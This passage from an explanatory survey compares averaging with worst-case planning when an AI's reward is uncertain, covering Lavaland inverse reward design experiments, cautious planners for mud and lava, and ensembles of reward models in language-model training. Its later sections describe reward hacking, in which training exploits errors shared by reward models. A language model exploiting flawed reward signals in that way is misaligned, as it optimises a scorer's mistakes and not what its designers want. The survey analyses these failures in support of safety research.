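A planner that maximizes the minimum treats every candidate necessity as if it were certainly real. Armstrong imagines a trillion trillion candidates of which only one matters. The planner will not let any of them fall to zero, however much it could gain by doing so. It behaves even worse if one has already fallen. In the earlier example, losing one candidate cut the average of the valuable part from 100 to 80. The minimum drops to 0, so the planner has nothing left to protect. It would let the valuable part shrink from 100 almost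 to nothing in exchange for a one-in-a-million chance of restoring the lost candidate.

The minimum does this because it contains no information about how to trade one thing against another. A designer could fix that by choosing more carefully which functions to take the minimum of, but Armstrong points out that this is much the same work as building a good average. If someone objects that averaging leads to some problem, the designer can ask how bad the problem is and how much she would give up to avoid it, then include both in the average. He doesn't claim to have proved that this always works.

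When Rob plans by the mean of the worst 5% of outcomes, he treats disaster as 20 times as likely as Alice's prior implies. If Alice has reason to think her prior understates disasters twentyfold, she can correct the prior, and Rob will weigh the higher risk properly against the length of a detour. Otherwise, following the rule leads him to take detours that aren't worth it.

Armstrong concedes that using a minimum may be safer in practice, because people who try to write down all their preferences and uncertainties may outsmart themselves. The lava example gives this some support. Under the earlier uniform prior from −9 to 9, a planner that averages crosses even if lava is really worth −1,000. A third of the draws from that prior are below −3, so a planner that takes the minimum over 50 draws is practically certain to go around. The prior doesn't include the real disaster, but it is wide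 because the software has no information about lava, and the minimum depends on that width.

Armstrong could answer that a wide prior on something new is a reason to expect trouble, and that the prior mean should be lower. Planning for the average works better if the designer sees this in advance, but planning for the worst case may work better if the designer doesn't.

### When an opponent chooses the unknowns

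A commenter on Armstrong's argument describes a case in which averaging over fixed probabilities seems wrong. A vehicle has to cross ground where an enemy has laid landmines, some of them duds. The enemy chose the positions to make an explosion as likely as possible. If the planner can predict the enemy's choice, it can average over the prediction as usual. Otherwise, it has to use game theory to work out the enemy's best strategy, which involves finding the worst probability distribution for the vehicle and so looks a lot like taking a minimum.

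A version with two routes illustrates the reply. The short route has five cells of dirt, the long one has seven, and an enemy has laid a mine on one of the routes. An explosion is worth −1,000, and half of all mines are duds, so a mine on the chosen route lowers the average score by 500. A planner that thinks each route is equally likely to be mined scores them at −255 and −257 and always takes the short one. An enemy who has studied the planner puts the mine there, and the vehicle averages −505.

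Planning for the worst mine position doesn't help, because the short route is worth −505 at worst and the long one −507, so this planner also takes the short route every time. Choosing the route by tossing a fair coin does help. The vehicle then averages −256 wherever the mine is, and no other plan has a better worst case.

*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* makes the same objection to Armstrong's approach. Demski argues that handling adversaries seems to require randomised choices, which a simple average over uncertain goals doesn't supply. He mentions quantilization, in which a machine picks at random from the best-scoring share of its options instead of taking the best one. He likes that the machine can safely search harder as it becomes more certain of its goal. He also accepts that game theory is more or less part of Bayesian thinking.

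So the landmine case counts more against using probabilities that ignore how the enemy will respond than against averaging itself. If the planner correctly predicts that the enemy mines the short route 50.2% of the time, both routes average −256. Averaging then gives the planner no reason to prefer either route or to toss the coin, even though it needs to toss the coin to stay unpredictable.

Lava is different because it stays where it is whatever Rob plans. A fixed probability is appropriate for terrain that nobody placed to catch him, but it would be a mistake if someone who knew his software could disguise the lava as dirt on whichever route he was going to take.

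## What experiments with cautious planners have shown

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested worst-case planning in 2017 on small grid maps called Lavaland. A designer writes a proxy reward for a training map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The robot then has to reach a target on a test map that is 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

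For comparison, if every cell had an independent 5% chance of being lava, a robot that ignored lava would touch it on about 40% of ten-cell routes (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). The figure would probably be lower on the actual maps, because the program that generated them tended to make neighbouring cells match. Lava therefore came in patches, and a route that met any lava tended to meet several cells of it.

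In two versions of the experiment, the robot had a feature for each terrain. One tested ordinary lava, and the other used the two sensors that disagree about lava. In two harder versions, the robot had no lava feature and received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn at random from a distribution that depended on the terrain. In one of these, Alice's proxy was a linear function of those numbers, fitted to 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target. In the other, her proxy assigned a reward to each label produced by a classifier trained on the same three terrains.

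The robot that combined inverse reward design with worst-case planning did substantially better than one that followed the proxy literally. When the proxy was a linear function of the 50 numbers, the results were much like those with terrain features. With the classifier, both robots did much worse.

The literal robot did worse because a single misclassified cell could attract it. If a map has five lava cells and the classifier picks one of its three labels at random for each, there is an 87% chance that at least one lava cell is labelled as the target. The cautious robot's problem was that its inference had to explain the proxy's behaviour with a linear reward, although the classifier's labels are not a linear function of the 50 numbers. When the linear reward fits badly, it is also harder to infer which values for lava remain possible.

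### What Lavaland cannot separate

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the preliminary comparison described earlier to choose their planner. The step-by-step minimum and the training baseline did best in it. They ran that comparison on the two versions with terrain features, so the main results for those versions may slightly overstate how well the planner works, and the harder versions are a fairer test.

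A bigger limitation is that one robot in the main experiment had both uncertainty about the reward and aversion to risk, while the literal robot had neither. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from inferring a posterior and how much from planning for the worst case. A third robot that maximized expected reward under the same posterior would have separated the two effects. If lava had its own feature with an independent prior, that robot would have avoided lava only if the prior average was low enough to justify the detour.

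Lavaland also favours caution, because the unfamiliar terrain is always bad. A robot that refused to enter any new kind of cell would get a perfect score, however long its detours were. A map where crossing some unfamiliar terrain was useful would have tested whether the robot was too cautious.

### Averaging and caution with the same beliefs

Two later studies included the missing comparison. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, studied a planner that maximizes a mixture of the average and the conditional value at risk:

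λ × (average return) + (1 − λ) × (average return in the worst cases)

With λ = 1 this is planning in expectation, and with λ = 0 only the worst cases count. On the two-route map with the symmetric prior, the short route averages −5 overall and −204.8 in the worst 5% of cases. Rob therefore crosses the lava only if λ is above about 0.99, so a weight of about 1% on the worst cases is enough to make him go round.

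In Brown and colleagues' first experiment, a factory owner decides whether to replace a machine's parts as it ages through four stages. Replacing parts is expensive. Waiting is cheaper on average but carries a small risk of a very high cost, and that cost grows as the machine ages. The planner used 2,000 samples from the prior and counted the worst 1% as the worst cases. When it planned in expectation, it never replaced any parts. With λ = 0, it always replaced them in the last stage and sometimes in the two stages before. The researchers report that intermediate settings greatly improved the worst cases while slightly lowering the average return.

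The second experiment resembles the lava problem more closely. A robot watched someone walk to an exit across white cells while avoiding red ones. It learned that red was probably worse than white, but not by how much. It then had to plan from a part of the map where the demonstration gave no guidance and the shortest route crossed red cells, and when it planned in expectation, it took that route.

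Putting all the weight on the worst cases (λ = 0) kept the robot completely off the unfamiliar red cells only when the planner measured returns relative to the demonstrator's. With that baseline, the planner became more willing to take the shortcut as λ rose. Without a baseline, it went through a red cell even at λ = 0, because white cells might also carry penalties and a long detour crosses many of them.

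Brown and colleagues evaluated these routes over the robot's own posterior, without choosing one reward as the truth. Planning in expectation must then give the highest average, and planning for the worst cases must give the best result in those cases. The experiment therefore shows the size of the trade-off between average and worst-case results, but not which planner does better when the posterior is wrong.

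Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, compared the planners while a program was still learning the true reward. The program asked a simulated designer questions about a series of 12 × 12 maps. After each batch of maps, one planner maximized the average reward under the current posterior, and another planned cautiously using the same posterior. A third planner was given the true reward, as a benchmark for measuring how much reward the other two missed.

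Liampas tried four cautious rules. Two took the mean reward for each cell and subtracted either the variance or 100 times the variance. The other two took the lowest reward for each cell from a sample of either 10 or 100 candidates. Subtracting the variance without multiplying it gave the best combination of low variance and little missed reward. In a sample map, the larger variance penalty and the minimum over 100 candidates both made the robot stay close to its starting point.

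While the planner was unsure what the designer wanted, even the best of these rules led it to choose safe routes that earned much less reward than the averaging planner's routes. The gap closed abruptly when the planner became almost certain of the true reward, because the posterior then had little variance left to penalize. Caution therefore lost the most reward early on, when the planner was also most likely to be wrong about something important.

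In another experiment, each new batch of maps introduced features absent from all earlier batches. While the program was very uncertain, the variance of the cautious planner's reward was almost half that of the averaging planner's. Both planners needed about 40 posterior updates to reach optimal performance, compared with at most 30 when every feature was present from the start.

Liampas measured missed reward and variance, so these results do not show that the cautious planner prevented disasters. If the true reward is drawn from the same probabilities that the planner uses, no planner can get a higher expected reward than the averaging planner. A planner that penalizes variance will also tend to have lower variance. A stronger test would use planners with a mistaken prior. For example, the experimenter could draw lava's value from the skewed prior while the planners used the symmetric one,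 then count the disasters and the needless detours.

### How a vehicle avoided mud without a cautious rule

The navigation study by Ellis and colleagues used a risk-averse rule that gives very uncertain terrain the lowest possible value. The rule did not apply to mud under either of the two priors they tried, so both Bayesian versions planned with mud's posterior mean, and the study's results come from ordinary averaging rather than risk aversion.

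One version used the nearly uniform prior described earlier. The other used an informed prior, which lets a designer express preferences among the terrains in advance. The informed prior lowered mud's posterior mean from −0.687 to −1.253. The researchers ran both versions and the maximum-likelihood method five times in each of three test scenarios. The table gives the average share of the route in mud and the average route length.

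| Method | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 31% mud, length 327 | 17% mud, length 267 | 90% mud, length 465 |
| Nearly uniform prior | 21% mud, length 336 | 0% mud, length 436 | 0% mud, length 455 |
| Informed prior | 6% mud, length 343 | 0% mud, length 431 | 0% mud, length 493 |

The length of the detour depended heavily on the map. In the first scenario, the informed prior reduced the share of mud from 31% to 6% with a route only 5% longer. In the third, the vehicle with the nearly uniform prior avoided mud and still took a slightly shorter route than the vehicle with the maximum-likelihood reward. In the second, the vehicle with the nearly uniform prior drove 63% further to avoid mud on 17% of the route, or about 3.7 units of extra driving for each unit of mud. That detour is worthwhile only if mud is very bad for the vehicle, and the simulation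 can't show whether it is because it measured time in mud, not damage.

Applying the cautious rule more readily could have made the vehicle less able to distinguish between terrains. With a threshold of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the nearly uniform version would have given both mud and grass the lowest value, −2, because the demonstrator had driven on so little grass that the software was nearly as uncertain about grass as about mud. The vehicle would then have had no reason to prefer grass to mud, although it prefers grass when it uses the posterior means.

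This study therefore supports improving the prior more than replacing the average. A lower mean for mud was enough to keep the vehicle out of it in two of the three scenarios. But that result depended on a prior that happened to suit the test, since the researchers had chosen mud as the dangerous terrain.

### Language models with several reward models

Developers of language models face a related problem with reward models, which represent people's preferences and score answers during training. Training can push the language model towards answers unlike those the reward model learned from, and the reward model may score these far too highly. One response is to train several reward models and combine their scores.

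*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) reviews three ways to combine scores from several reward models: take the average, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. According to the paper, Coste and colleagues found in 2024 that the last two, which are the cautious rules, reduced exploitation of errors in the reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that using several models helped, but that the lowest score could do worse than the average when there were too few models or their errors were correlated.

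Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one formula, which is equivalent to the earlier one for the certainty equivalent under exponential utility, with the models' scores in place of a gamble's payoffs. As before, the formula gives the average when *a* is near zero, and the average minus a/2 times the variance when the scores are normally distributed. As *a* grows without limit, the result approaches the lowest score.

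Real scores may be far from normally distributed. Suppose eight reward models score an answer 1 and two score it −1. The average is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64. At a = 1, the exact formula gives 0.18 and the variance penalty gives 0.28. At a = 10, the exact formula gives −0.84, but the variance penalty gives −2.6, far below the lowest score any model gave.

The variance is also hard to estimate from so few models. With five, the typical error is about 71% of the true variance. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as a default for small sets, because finer details of the distribution are even harder to estimate.

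According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), taking the lowest score from several reward models prevents training from exploiting them as long as at least one does not overestimate the true reward. Suppose each of five models has a 30% chance of overrating an unfamiliar answer. If their errors are independent, all five overrate it only 0.24% of the time. That rises to 30% if they always make the same errors, and the lowest score then offers no more protection than a single model.

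Two recent papers build on this approach. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) adapts the worst-case rule to a method that learns from people's comparisons without training a separate reward model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) accounts for uncertainty about the reward during training, estimating it from several reward models or by prompting a language model.

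Caution helps with unfamiliar answers only when the models disagree about them. In inverse reward design, samples from the posterior disagree about lava whenever the prior for it is wide. Separately trained reward models may not disagree, since they may all extrapolate in the same way. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, cite a study by Gleave and Irving in which the estimated uncertainty of language reward models was only weakly related to their actual errors. Asking people about the answers on which the models disagreed also worked no better than asking about answers chosen at random.

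Another kind of caution is to keep the language model close to a reference model during its initial training on fixed data. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative initial training did not make later training safer when the model encountered unfamiliar inputs, and that it made the model exploit errors in the reward more. This is evidence that staying close to familiar behaviour is not always safe, but the paper did not test using the lowest score or a variance penalty.

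### When every reward model makes the same mistake

Afrin and Shihab calculate how much averaging helps when errors are correlated. Suppose there are J reward models, each with an error variance of σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ. The variance of the average error is then

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

The variance of the models' average is 0.1σ² with ten independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.55σ², about what 1.8 independent models would give. Adding more models at that correlation could never do better than two independent ones. Afrin and Shihab report that in Eisenstein and colleagues' work, models that already differed before they learned to predict preferences were more useful than models that differed only in that last stage of training, although some errors were still common to all of them.

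Choosing among many answers magnifies whatever error remains. Suppose a program generates K answers and picks the one with the highest average score. If the average error has variance v and its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, Afrin and Shihab prove that the expected overestimate of the chosen answer is at most

√(2v ln K)

apart from any constant error that affects every answer to the same question equally. With 100 answers and σ = 1, the limit is about 0.96 for ten independent models and 2.25 for ten models with a correlation of 0.5. The expected loss of quality, compared with the best of the 100 answers, is at most twice as large.

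No calculation based only on the models' scores can detect an error they all share. If every model scores a certain kind of answer 5 points too high, the scores are the same as they would be if those answers were 5 points better and the models were right. The shared error raises both the average and the lowest score by 5 and leaves the variance unchanged, so a cautious rule that uses these quantities removes none of it. If several reward models for Rob all recorded the old burial ground as ordinary grass, they would all give it the same value, and he would drive across it whichever rule he used.

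Detecting an error that all the reward models share requires evidence from outside the set, such as a person's judgement or a program that checks whether an answer is correct. Researchers often use another, stronger model as the standard, but any random errors in that model make all the reward models look wrong in the same way. Afrin and Shihab show that if these errors have variance τ² and are independent of the reward models' errors, they add τ² to the estimated variance of the average error without affecting the disagreement between the reward models.

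Two outside standards can correct for this if their errors are independent of each other and of the reward models' errors. The researcher measures each reward model's error against both standards and calculates how the two sets of measurements vary together. The standards' own errors then cancel on average, leaving the reward models' errors. Afrin and Shihab consider the method most credible when the standards work differently, such as an exact checker and a separate language model. Two closely related language models would be less suitable because they may share errors.
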